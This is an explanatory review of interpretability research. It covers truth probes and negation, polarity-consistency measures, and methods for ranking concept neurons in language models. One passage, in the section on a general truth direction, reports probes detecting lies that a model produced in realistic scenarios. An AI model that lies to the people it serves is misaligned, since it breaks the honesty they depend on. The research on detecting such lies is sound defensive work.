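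Co-occurring topics are a particular problem for presence pairs, because texts about ambition also tend to be about work and success. Abdelwahab and colleagues spread their examples over eleven settings, including sport, politics and music. They kept only pairs in which a classifier had labelled one example as containing the concept and the other as lacking it. They also probed the embedding of the final token before any layer had added context, and accuracy was close to 50%. This rules out the possibility that the last token alone reveals the label, but other words in the sentence still could. *SLAM* (2026) studies grammatical constructions with 46,579 pairs drawn from finance, biology, sports, fiction and news so that differences in topic average out.

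A stricter test uses negative examples that share the positive example's topic. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, test concept detectors on such "hard negatives". For the concept of JSON, a data format, a hard negative is code that manipulates data structures but never refers to JSON. A detector that responds to programming in general would fail this test, even though it would pass one that used unrelated texts as negatives.

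In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tries to control most of these factors together. Wilam measures the activations of individual neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for programming code, using three sets of prompts for each element of the Python language. For the "for" loop, set A contains real loops, set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as inside a comment, and set C contains ordinary code. Subtracting the average activation over B from the average over A removes the response to the word itself. Set C shows how much each neuron normally varies at a similar position, and Wilam reports the difference in units of that variation. A program generates the surrounding code, draws names, length and nesting at the rates found in a large collection of Python files, and records every choice.

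These sets match on average, not prompt by prompt. For compound statements (the class of Python statements that includes "for" loops), the other code elements nearby still differed between A and B. The results also depended on the mixture of surroundings. Wilam drew the whole set of prompts twice to see how much the profile of neuron responses changed by chance. Reweighting the recorded factors to other proportions typically changed the profile more than twice as much as redrawing the prompts did.

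## Whether the pairs measure the concept or the wording

A probe that detects truth should change its answer when someone negates a sentence. For example, it should label "The Earth orbits the Sun" true and "The Earth doesn't orbit the Sun" false, although the two sentences share nearly all their words. Many truth probes fail this test, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether the probes or the models cause the failure.

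### Probes trained on affirmative statements

The dispute began with a probe by Azaria and Mitchell, a neural network with three hidden layers that used a language model's activations to label statements as true or false. Its training data were almost entirely affirmative statements about topics such as cities and chemical elements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probe for Meta's LLaMA 30B. They trained it on all topics but one, tested it on the remaining topic and kept the best of ten probes. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%. They then tested it on negated statements about science and about companies, roughly half of which were true. The ranges below cover three late layers.

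| Test statements | Training statements | Science (%) | Companies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Affirmative, other topics | 81.0–82.6 | 72.2–76.6 |
| Negated | Affirmative, other topics | 37.3–40.8 | 43.1–55.5 |
| Negated | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated statements from the other column's topic | 52.6–60.1 | 56.7–62.9 |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had found a feature that accompanies truth in the training data but is not truth. The science scores in the second row support this conclusion. A probe that had found nothing relevant would score about 50%, whereas a score of 37% means that reversing every answer would give 63%. The probe therefore detected something whose link with truth reverses under negation, as association does. The company scores are closer to chance, so they are weaker evidence.

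The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. The negated company statements that Levinstein and Herrmann added to the training data made up 550 of its roughly 16,600 statements, or 3%. The other training statements included affirmative versions of the negated science statements in the test. A probe that had learned to label "The Earth orbits the Sun" as true could easily give the same label to "The Earth doesn't orbit the Sun".

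Such a failure has at least three possible explanations. The model may have no representation of truth that covers both kinds of sentence. It may represent the negation and the content separately, without combining them at the layer being studied. Or the probe may have learned a different concept, such as association or topic, in which case its failure is not evidence about how the model represents truth.

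### A second direction

Marks and Tegmark looked for the source of the problem by plotting activations from LLaMA-2 models along the directions in which they varied most. True and false statements separated clearly within most of their datasets, but not always in the same direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y", while in the 70-billion-parameter model the two directions were the same. In the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, these statements clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

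The results also varied across layers. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements about the locations of cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles around layer 12 and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model represents both truth and "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China. If so, how the two directions line up depends on which feature is stronger.

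Bürger and colleagues expressed a similar idea with their general truth direction $t_G$ and the direction $t_P$, which is the association contrast. Under their formula, the average difference between true and false statements is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. Suppose that a probe scores each statement by its projection onto the affirmative difference. How well it separates negated statements then depends on

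$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe also works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it scores at chance, and if $t_P$ is longer, it gets the labels backwards. This rule is exact only for a probe built from the difference between averages, but it accounts for all three patterns that Marks and Tegmark saw and for the below-chance scores on LLaMA 30B.

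To test whether $t_G$ exists, Bürger and colleagues collected about 45,000 statements, including six topics in affirmative and negated form. They estimated both directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct from all topics but one, then classified the statements on the remaining topic. $t_G$ was accurate for both polarities, while $t_P$ was accurate for affirmative statements but almost always wrong for negated ones. The general direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not used in training, and the same structure appeared in three other models. In this test they first subtracted each dataset's average, which is possible only with a batch of statements of known polarity and a balanced mix of true and false. Their full classifier, which has to set its own threshold, distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. For lies that the model itself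 produced in realistic scenarios, they reported 95% accuracy in the first version of the work and 93.8% later.

True and false numerical comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated along $t_G$ only. Bürger and colleagues infer that the model treats these statements as neither affirmative nor negated. Alternatively, $t_P$ may track association, and two numbers are not associated the way Paris and France are. Two directions may also be too few. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) found up to five perpendicular directions in some models that could each flip the answers to simple factual statements.

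### The model or the training data

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the outcome depends more on the model than on the probe. For each of the same six topics, they trained four types of probe on the affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as success.

| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
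|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the type of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann attributed to the probes comes from the models, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Probes they trained on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes could not create the separation by themselves. But this check used affirmative statements about animals, which a model could separate by association alone.

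The result clearly depends on the model, but a model that fails this test may still have a general truth direction, $t_G$. An AUROC of 0.5 is roughly where $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$ changes sign, so the test shows which of the two directions is longer, not whether $t_G$ exists. Llama-2-13B-Chat failed on two topics in the test by Bao and colleagues, yet Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional structure in it.

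Vicidomini provides a cleaner test by holding the model and the layer fixed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The near-total reversal therefore came from the choice of statements used to fit the direction. It also occurred in a much smaller model than Llama-2-7B, which suggests that size is not the only factor. However, this comparison covers only one model.

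The result fits the formula above. The cosine between Vicidomini's affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If true and false statements are equally far apart in both polarities, then

$$\cos(t_A, t_N) = \frac{|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2}{|t_G|^2 + |t_P|^2}$$

where $t_A$ and $t_N$ are the two truth directions, and $t_P$ must be about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$. Vicidomini also ran the label-free method on pairs of both polarities. The direction it found had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$. Vicidomini counts this as a success, because the method recovered $t_P$ without being told which sentences were negated. For anyone looking for truth it is a warning, since the largest difference within the pairs was one of association.

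The best evidence that a model lacks a general truth direction is a different measurement by Bao and colleagues. For each layer, they pooled affirmative, negated and compound statements on a topic, then compared the variation between true and false statements with the variation within each group. Pooling the two polarities largely cancels $t_P$, which leaves mostly $t_G$. Llama-2-7B showed a peak only for Spanish translations and little separation on the other topics. But this shows only that $t_G$ is weak relative to everything else that varies, so a probe trained on both polarities might still find it.

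### Polarity-aware probing

Sadiekh and colleagues turned the question around and measured how consistent a probe is across opposite statements. They applied contrast-consistent search to their matched safe and harmful statements. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the probabilities that the probe assigns to the safe statement followed by "Yes" and by "No", and let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be those for the harmful statement. Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so $s^+$ should be close to $h^-$, and $s^-$ to $h^+$. Polar Consistency measures the departure from this:

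$$\mathrm{PC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s^+ - h^-)^2 + (s^- - h^+)^2\right]\cdot \mathrm{sign}(s^+ - h^+)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(h^- - s^-)$$

It is negative when the probe prefers the safe statement under one ending and the harmful statement under the other. The Contradiction Index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

$$\mathrm{CI} = s^+ h^+ + s^- h^-$$

The first three rows below are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues. The last applies the formulas to a probe that has learned nothing.

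| Case | $s^+$ | $s^-$ | $h^+$ | $h^-$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Uninformative | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The best Polar Consistency scores are near zero, but an uninformative probe also scores zero. Neither measure shows which statement the probe favours. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore interpret both alongside separation accuracy, the share of statements that the probe correctly sorts into safe and harmful.

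The experiments covered 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. One dataset had 622 pairs, some of them negations and others independently worded. The other had 625 pairs that were meant to differ only by negation. In the second dataset, "not" appeared in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so the word alone barely distinguished the two. Among models with at least 2 billion parameters, the analysis included only layers with a separation accuracy of at least 62.5%. Switching between the datasets changed Polar Consistency by 0.030 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.073. Replacing "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322.

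Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the measures respond to real negation rather than surface patterns. In GPT-2 Large, the separation between safe and harmful statements collapsed when "ttt" replaced "not". In a version of DeBERTa trained to detect hate speech, the separation changed little, so it cannot have depended on the negation. Other replacements, such as "moo", "432" and a row of slashes, did not affect the two measures consistently in small models. But every replacement reduced accuracy wherever the separation was originally good.

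For most of the larger models, the control rules out a probe that depends entirely on the other words. It is less clear whether those models understand negation. Replacing "not" with a nonsense word removes the negation but can also disrupt the sentence, and the labels stayed the same even where they no longer made sense. For example, "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles" was still labeled harmful. The original statement, with "not", was paired with "Women excel in leadership roles", which is a rewording rather than a strict negation.

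The consistency was modest, since in larger models the median Contradiction Index associated with a separation accuracy of at least 75% was 0.410, not far below the 0.50 of an uninformative probe. Safe and harmful statements may differ in whether a model treats them as true, but they also differ in tone and social acceptability, so a probe could separate them without detecting a belief.

### How models process negation

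If models often mishandle negation in their answers, a probe's failure may reflect the model's own difficulty. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?". They used 105,048 examples from six benchmarks, with four ways of expressing negation. Looking only at questions that a model had first answered correctly, they found that eight models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. (The negated question is an odd one, and some repetitions may come from treating "not" as a slip.)

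The models had already given the right answer, so these failures do not come from missing knowledge. The more confident a model was in that answer, the more often it repeated it when the query was negated.

Yoon and colleagues then studied cases in which a model successfully changed its answer. In Gemma 3 12B, adding the negation moved the representation of the prompt's last token in a similar direction across questions, with an average cosine of 0.853 between individual shifts and the mean shift at layer 22. Subtracting the mean shift in the middle layers restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Later in the network, some attention heads drew less on words like "Spain" and others drew more on "the capital of", while certain MLP neurons promoted a favourite alternative such as "Paris".

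Pairs that differ only in "not" can therefore mislead a search for concept neurons. A neuron that promotes "Paris" whenever a question about capitals contains a negation would show a large difference within the pair about Spain. It would look like a neuron for Madrid or for truth, although it represents neither. In the same model, only 1% of the later neurons accounted for 39.7% of the estimated positive contribution to the change of answer.

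Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested whether models keep negation apart from content and then combine the two. Their prompts gave one or three assumptions and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. If the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim is "John visited PlaceA", the claim is false. If the claim is about PlaceB, nothing follows. Doan and colleagues describe this with two variables. The match $m$ is 1 if assumption and claim describe the same event and 0 otherwise, and the relative polarity is $\rho = p_a p_c$, where $p_a$ and $p_c$ are 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The answer then depends on

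$$r = m\rho$$

with 1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for undetermined. Because the places are invented, a model cannot rely on familiar associations between names.

Three of the seven models tested were more than 85% accurate on every test, and two of these were examined closely. When given three assumptions, only one of which matched the claim, Qwen3-8B was 98.9% accurate and Phi-4 Mini Instruct was 89.4% accurate. Adding or removing a negation in the matching assumption shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant assumption.

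Doan and colleagues then searched for 64 directions that carried each variable, swapped that part of the activations between two prompts, and checked whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. For the claim's polarity, the prediction held in 88.1% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 77.0% in Phi-4 Mini, counting only the worst result among several controls. For the assumption's polarity, it held in 70.2% and 68.3%. These scores were highest at the last word of the claim and fell considerably by the position where the model gives its answer. A probe may therefore detect polarity on its own at one position and its combination with content at another.

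### Truth and topic in mathematics

Association is a difficult confound because sentences that link closely associated terms are usually true, but mathematics has useful exceptions. A group is a set with an operation that obeys certain rules, and it is abelian if the order of the elements in the operation makes no difference, as with the integers under addition. The rearrangements of three objects form a group called $S_3$, which textbooks often use as the first example of a non-abelian group. "$S_3$ is an abelian group" is therefore false, even though the two terms are closely associated.

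Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, uses the term "near misses" for such cases, where the object belongs to a broader category but not to the one named. He used 2,604 affirmative and negated statements about 18 mathematical objects, including 264 near misses, and two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason. He trained a linear probe to predict truth from the model's activations at the last token of statements about every structure but one. He then tested it on the structure he had left out, so the probe could not have learned in training which objects belong to that structure. Its AUROC on near misses and genuine members was about 0.85 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in the 32-billion-parameter model. A probe on word counts scored 0.20 in the same test.

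The probe might still have recognised the object and ignored the rest of the sentence. This would often give the right answer, because some objects belong to many structures and others to few. To test for this shortcut, Gangloff averaged the activations over all statements with the same object, phrasing and polarity, which removes information about the structure. A probe trained on these averages scored between 0.41 and 0.43. When he compared only statements about the same object, so that recognising the object could not help, the original type of probe scored 0.90 or more in both models.

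The same activations gave a very different result with concept vectors. A concept vector is the average activation over texts about a concept minus the average over all concepts, and a new text's score is the projection of its activation onto that vector. "The integers are not a field" scored almost the same as "The integers are a field", with a difference of at most 0.09 standard deviations in the smaller model and 0.17 in the larger. Texts about $S_3$ also scored higher for "abelian group" than texts about the integers. Gangloff concludes that concept vectors measure what a text is about.

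A probe detected truth in the same two models, so a failure on negated queries can come entirely from the measurement method. Even the success of concept vectors at recognising topics may depend largely on wording. They separated texts about a concept from other texts with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 in most layers, while a method that used only word statistics scored 0.98. Gangloff's truth results come from template sentences and a small set of objects, so they do not show how well the probe would work on ordinary mathematical prose.

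### What a failure on negated queries implies

Some notation helps distinguish a model that has combined negation with content from one that holds them separately. Let $\alpha$ be 1 if the subject and attribute belong together and −1 if they do not, and let $p$ be the polarity, 1 for affirmative wording and −1 for negative. The truth value is then $\tau = \alpha p$, which is 1 for true and −1 for false.

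Suppose a model represents $\alpha$ and $p$ along separate directions and represents nothing else relevant. As in the second coin example, a linear probe can add the two but not multiply them, so its AUROC is 0.5 when all four combinations of truth and polarity are equally common. If a linear probe works on both polarities and on new topics, the model must have combined $\alpha$ and $p$ itself.

That is why the successes of Bürger and colleagues, Vicidomini and Gangloff are stronger evidence here than the failures of probes trained on affirmative statements. The following results would help distinguish the explanations.

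| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A probe trained on affirmative statements scores far below chance on negated ones | The probe has learned association or something else that reverses |
| A linear probe trained on both polarities works on new topics | The model has combined negation and content, and any earlier failure came from the probe's training |
| That probe fails, but linear probes for association and for polarity both succeed | The model holds them separately at that layer and position |
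| All of these probes fail | The information is absent there or not linearly readable |

A probe with a hidden layer is less useful here because it can multiply $\alpha$ by $p$ itself, so its success would not show that the model had done so. Levinstein and Herrmann's results do not show which explanation applies to LLaMA 30B, because too few of their training statements were negated. A linear probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements would be a better test.

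Negation does not change whether a sentence is about birds, so a probe for that concept should still give a high score when "not" is added. If the score drops, the probe is responding to something besides the topic. If the score stays high, the probe might still be responding to the word "robin". Testing for that requires a different comparison, such as a sentence about a person called Robin.

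## Scoring neurons from query pairs

Comparing sentences about robins with sentences about people called Robin can also be applied to single neurons. The researcher runs both kinds of sentence through the model and records each neuron's activation at one position, such as the word "robin". After many pairs, each neuron has one column of activations for the positive queries and another for the negative ones. To rank the neurons, the researcher reduces each neuron's two columns to a single score, and different scoring methods can put different neurons at the top.

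### From two columns to one number

The cheapest score is a difference of means. Let $q(z)$ be a neuron's average activation over all inputs with label $z$. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, rank neurons by

$$r = \sum_{z,z' \in Z} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

They call this ranking "probeless" because it does not involve training a classifier. With only two labels, it orders neurons by $|\bar a^+ - \bar a^-|$, the gap between the averages of the two columns. The only cost is running the model on the queries, averaging and sorting. (Antverg and Belinkov count each number in a layer's output vector as a neuron, as do most studies that compare rankings.)

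Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, score a neuron for one concept by adding up the absolute differences between its average activation for that concept and for each of the others. This sum can mislead when there are several concepts. Suppose the concepts are places, people and dates. A neuron that averages 1 for places and 0 for the others scores 1 + 1 = 2 for places. A neuron that averages 2 for people and 0 for the others also scores 2 for places, although its average is the same for places and dates. Subtracting the average of the other concepts and keeping the sign separates the two neurons (+1 and −1), but it also puts any neuron that switches off in response to places at the bottom of the ranking.

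A difference of means also ignores how much a neuron varies. Average precision avoids this by using only the order of the activations. Suau and colleagues used it to rank neurons, as Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) report in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*. The researcher sorts all the queries from the highest activation to the lowest. If $P(k)$ is the share of positive queries among the first $k$, and there are $n$ positive queries in total, then

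$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{query } k \text{ is positive}} P(k)$$

The score is 1 if every positive query ranks above every negative one. If the order is random, the score is close to the share of queries that are positive. In ordinary text that share is lower for a rare concept than for a common one, so their scores are not comparable. Query pairs fix the share at one half for every concept. Computing the score takes one sort per neuron.

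Neither score accounts for how the queries are paired. A simple score that does is the share of pairs in which the neuron activates more on the positive query. The table shows all three scores for invented activations from four pairs.

| Neuron | Positive queries | Negative queries | Difference of means | Average precision | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 100% |
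| Q | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 9.0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 25% |
| R | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 100% |

The difference of means gives P and Q the same score, although Q's score comes from one unusual sentence. Average precision scores P too low because P's activation depends mostly on the sentence frame, even though it rises by exactly 1 whenever the concept is present. The share of pairs handles P well, but it gives a perfect score to any consistent difference, however small and whatever its cause. For example, if every negative query contains "not", a neuron whose activation falls slightly in response to that word will score 100%.

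*Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* gives every neuron in every layer a correlation-based separability score, computed from the last token of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. In Qwen3, the layer averages peaked in the early layers for syntax and word forms, and in the middle to late layers for conceptual understanding. Correlation can miss a constant shift in activation. Neuron P's two columns differ by a constant, so the correlation between them is 1, just as it would be if the concept had no effect. Correlating the activations with the label, or testing the differences within pairs, avoids this problem.

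Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, divide the difference of means by its sampling error, using Welch's t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar a^+ - \bar a^-}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n + s_-^2/n}}$$

where $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are the variances of the two columns. They take the absolute value of each activation at the last token and keep the 1% of units with the highest $t$. Because this test treats the columns as independent samples, neuron P gets a $t$ of only 0.55. Units that are more active for ungrammatical sentences have a negative $t$ and drop out.

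Even so, the selection was stable across different samples of pairs. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, mainly scoring units of the residual stream. When they split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and selected units from each half separately, between 63% and 95% of the units were the same, compared with 1% expected by chance. In a control with random labels on grammatical sentences, the overlap was 1.03%. This control rules out units that rank highly just because they are always very active but, like other controls with random labels, it does not rule out units that respond to a wording difference between the two sides of the pairs. Units for two kinds of phenomenon also overlapped with those selected from other test sets, so the sentence templates of one benchmark are unlikely to explain all of the results.

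The last type of score comes from a linear probe trained on all the neurons together. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, write the general form of its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid a_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |\theta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

Here $a_i$ contains every neuron's activation on query $i$, $y_i$ is the label, and neuron $j$'s score is the absolute value of its weight, $|\theta_j|$. The $\lambda_1$ penalty (L1, or lasso) pushes most weights to exactly zero, which makes the probe sparse. The $\lambda_2$ penalty (L2, or ridge) shrinks all the weights without setting any to zero. The elastic net uses both penalties.

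This takes more work than averaging, since the researcher must train a probe for every concept and choose the penalties. The weights also depend on each neuron's scale. Neuron R would need ten times P's weight to change the prediction by the same amount, so it would incur a larger penalty. Sajjad and colleagues recommend rescaling the activations beforehand because their variance differs greatly between layers.

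### How far the methods agree

Antverg and Belinkov compared the difference of means with two rankings based on probes. One ranked neurons by their weights in a linear probe. The other fitted a normal distribution to the activations for each label, then added neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the predictions. They tested 156 settings, covering 13 grammatical attributes, nine languages and three layers of multilingual BERT. In every setting, the three rankings shared more of their top 100 neurons than the 1.7 expected by chance. The linear probe and the difference of means usually agreed most.

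Deciding which ranking is best is harder. The usual test is to train a classifier on only the top-ranked neurons and measure its accuracy, but Antverg and Belinkov found that this accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the ranking. In about half of the settings, one classifier did better with randomly chosen neurons, or even with the ranking reversed, than another did with its own best neurons. With few neurons, the linear classifier was more accurate using the normal-distribution ranking than using its own. Ranking by the difference of means usually gave lower accuracy than either, but it did best when they changed the activations to see which neurons the model used.

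Fan and colleagues compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. One of them, intersection over union (IoU), uses a threshold to label a neuron on or off for each word, then measures how closely the "on" words match the words that belong to the concept. The table gives results for parts of speech in BERT. The two accuracy columns show the accuracy of a separate classifier given only the selected neurons. The last column shows each method's average overlap with the other methods, where overlap is the number of neurons two lists share divided by the number that appear on either list.

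| Method | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.269 |
| Elastic net | – | – | 0.258 |
| L1 probe | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.240 |
| L2 probe | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.177 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.156 |
| Normal distribution | – | – | 0.086 |
| Random choice | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.021 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, but this is true of only some pairs of methods. The difference of means and the elastic net shared up to 66%, and the elastic net and the L1 probe up to 64%. The L2 probe never shared more than 29% with another method. The difference of means and IoU shared at most 30%, although both work directly from activations.

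The results support using the difference of means for a first ranking that takes little compute. It had the highest consensus in nearly every layer tested, and its score fell only slightly in BERT's last layer, where the L1 and elastic-net probes agreed much less with other methods. But agreement does not prove that a ranking is right. Fan and colleagues warn that similar methods can form a "lobby" and outvote a better method that differs from them. The L1 and elastic-net probes, for example, differ only in the elastic net's added L2 penalty. All the methods also use the same labelled words, so if a label always comes with some feature of the wording, every method could agree on neurons that respond to that feature.

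The last row shows that 30 randomly chosen neurons gave an accuracy of 0.81 and 100 gave 0.92. Guessing would give 0.50, because half of the test words belonged to the concept. A classifier can therefore identify a part of speech from almost any moderately large group of neurons. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) addresses part of this problem by applying control tasks to small sets of top-ranked neurons. A researcher who claims to have found "concept neurons" should also compare them with random sets of the same size.

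### Why single neurons mislead

A neuron that scores high for birds may also respond to other concepts. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a unit in Gemma that was in the top 1% for 52 of the 67 grammatical phenomena. The unit would have looked specialized if a researcher had tested only one of those 52. Scoring the same neuron on other concepts reveals the overlap, but only for the concepts tested.

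*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes that a neuron can also separate concepts by the range in which its activation falls. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 0 for fish, 1 for birds and 2 for mammals. If fish and mammals are equally common, the difference of means between birds and the rest is zero, and average precision is low. A linear probe on this neuron alone would fail to separate birds from the other animals, but a rule that picks activations around 1 would identify every bird.

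Conversely, one concept may be spread over many neurons. Sajjad and colleagues call these "group neurons" and point out that methods that score neurons separately cannot find them. Testing combinations directly is impractical. A layer with 6,144 neurons has almost 19 million pairs, and finding the best larger group is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

Correlated neurons are also a problem because each score divides credit among them differently. Suppose two neurons have identical activations, and a probe needs a total weight of $w$ on them. Their L1 penalty is proportional to $|\theta_1| + |\theta_2|$, which equals $w$ for any split into nonnegative parts, so the L1 probe can give all the weight to either copy, and the choice is arbitrary. The L2 penalty is proportional to $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2$, which is lowest when each copy has $w/2$, so each looks half as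 important as it would alone. The difference of means gives both copies full credit, so its top 50 neurons may repeat the same information many times.

A probe can also give a large weight to a neuron that carries no information about the concept. Let the label $Y$ and irrelevant noise $u$ each be +1 or −1, set by separate fair coin flips. Neuron 1 has the activation $Y + u$ and neuron 2 has the activation $u$. Neuron 2 has the same average for both labels, but subtracting it from neuron 1 gives exactly $Y$. With a weak penalty, a linear probe gives the two neurons weights of equal size and opposite sign. Someone who read the weights as a list of concept neurons would wrongly include neuron 2.

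Neurons can still be useful units of analysis despite these problems. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which many researchers have turned to because they expect learned features to be cleaner than neurons. This supports describing a computation with a modest number of neurons, although it does not guarantee that each neuron has one meaning.

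### Calibrated concept profiles

Wilam accepts that a single neuron can respond to several concepts. His calibrated concept profiles, published in November 2026, measure each neuron's response in a stated unit, with a known amount of noise. They use the three sets of prompts described earlier: real "for" loops (A), the word "for" in other roles (B) and ordinary code (C).

Each element of Python has eight "cores", or basic shapes. For example, one core for the "for" loop runs over a range of numbers, and another exits the loop early. A program places each core in 90 surroundings, which gives 720 prompts for set A, and builds another 720 for set B. The names, numbers and neighbouring code follow the rates found in 253,398 Python files. Wilam built prompts for 188 elements and kept the 169 whose first token was nearly always the same in A and B, because a neuron might otherwise respond to a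 difference in that token.

The model, OpenCoder-1.5B, has 24 layers of 6,144 MLP neurons, or 147,456 in total. Wilam reads their activations at the element's first token, such as "for". An activation of 0.5 could be enormous for one neuron and trivial for another, so set C supplies a reference for ordinary behaviour. Wilam sorts the positions in C by type of token (keyword, identifier, symbol, or newline and indent) and by fifth of the prompt, which gives 20 kinds of position. For each neuron and kind of position, $\mu_0$ is the average activation and $\sigma_0$ its standard deviation. The profile entry for neuron $j$ is

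$$\pi_j = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in A}\frac{a_j(x) - \mu_{0,j}}{\sigma_{0,j}} - \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in B}\frac{a_j(x) - \mu_{0,j}}{\sigma_{0,j}}$$

with $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ taken from the kind of position at which the model meets the token. An entry of 2 means that the neuron's response to a real loop exceeds its response to the bare word by two of its usual standard deviations.

To find out how much of a profile is noise, Wilam draws all the prompts again, with the same cores in new surroundings. The distance between the two resulting profiles is

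$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine between them. This distance is the noise unit. If the profiles of two Python elements are $3d$ apart, for instance, they differ three times as much as two draws of the same element. The median cosine between draws was 0.986, so $d$ was about 0.17. In most cases, 56 of the 720 prompts were enough to reach a cosine of 0.99 with the full profile.

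Wilam also tested whether the arithmetic alone could produce these profiles by shuffling the labels of A and B for 31 elements. The real profile was typically 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones, and at least 7.2 times as large for every element.

An element's "carriers" are the 5% of neurons with the largest entries, 7,373 in all. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 5%. The table gives the overlaps for "for" at the end of the model's main training.

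| Comparison | Overlap of carriers |
|---|---|
| The same loops, prompts drawn twice | 87% |
| Indented loops and loops at the start of a line | 49% |
| "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension (a compact way to build a list) | 25–27% |

Indented and unindented "for" are separate tokens with almost unrelated vectors in the model's lookup table, yet the neurons that carry them overlap far more than chance would predict. When "for" appears in two different grammatical roles, the two sets of carriers share fewer neurons, but still about five times as many as expected by chance. So neither the token nor the grammatical role alone determines which neurons are carriers. Carriers occur in every layer and are most common among neurons that carry many other Python elements, which is further evidence against labelling any of them "the for-loop neuron".

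A linear probe was much less informative here. After the earliest training checkpoint, probes separated A from B with a median accuracy of 99.8%, so accuracy could barely improve at later checkpoints. But the profiles kept changing, with a typical profile moving by 8.6 noise units per 1,000 steps early in training and 3.6 later on.

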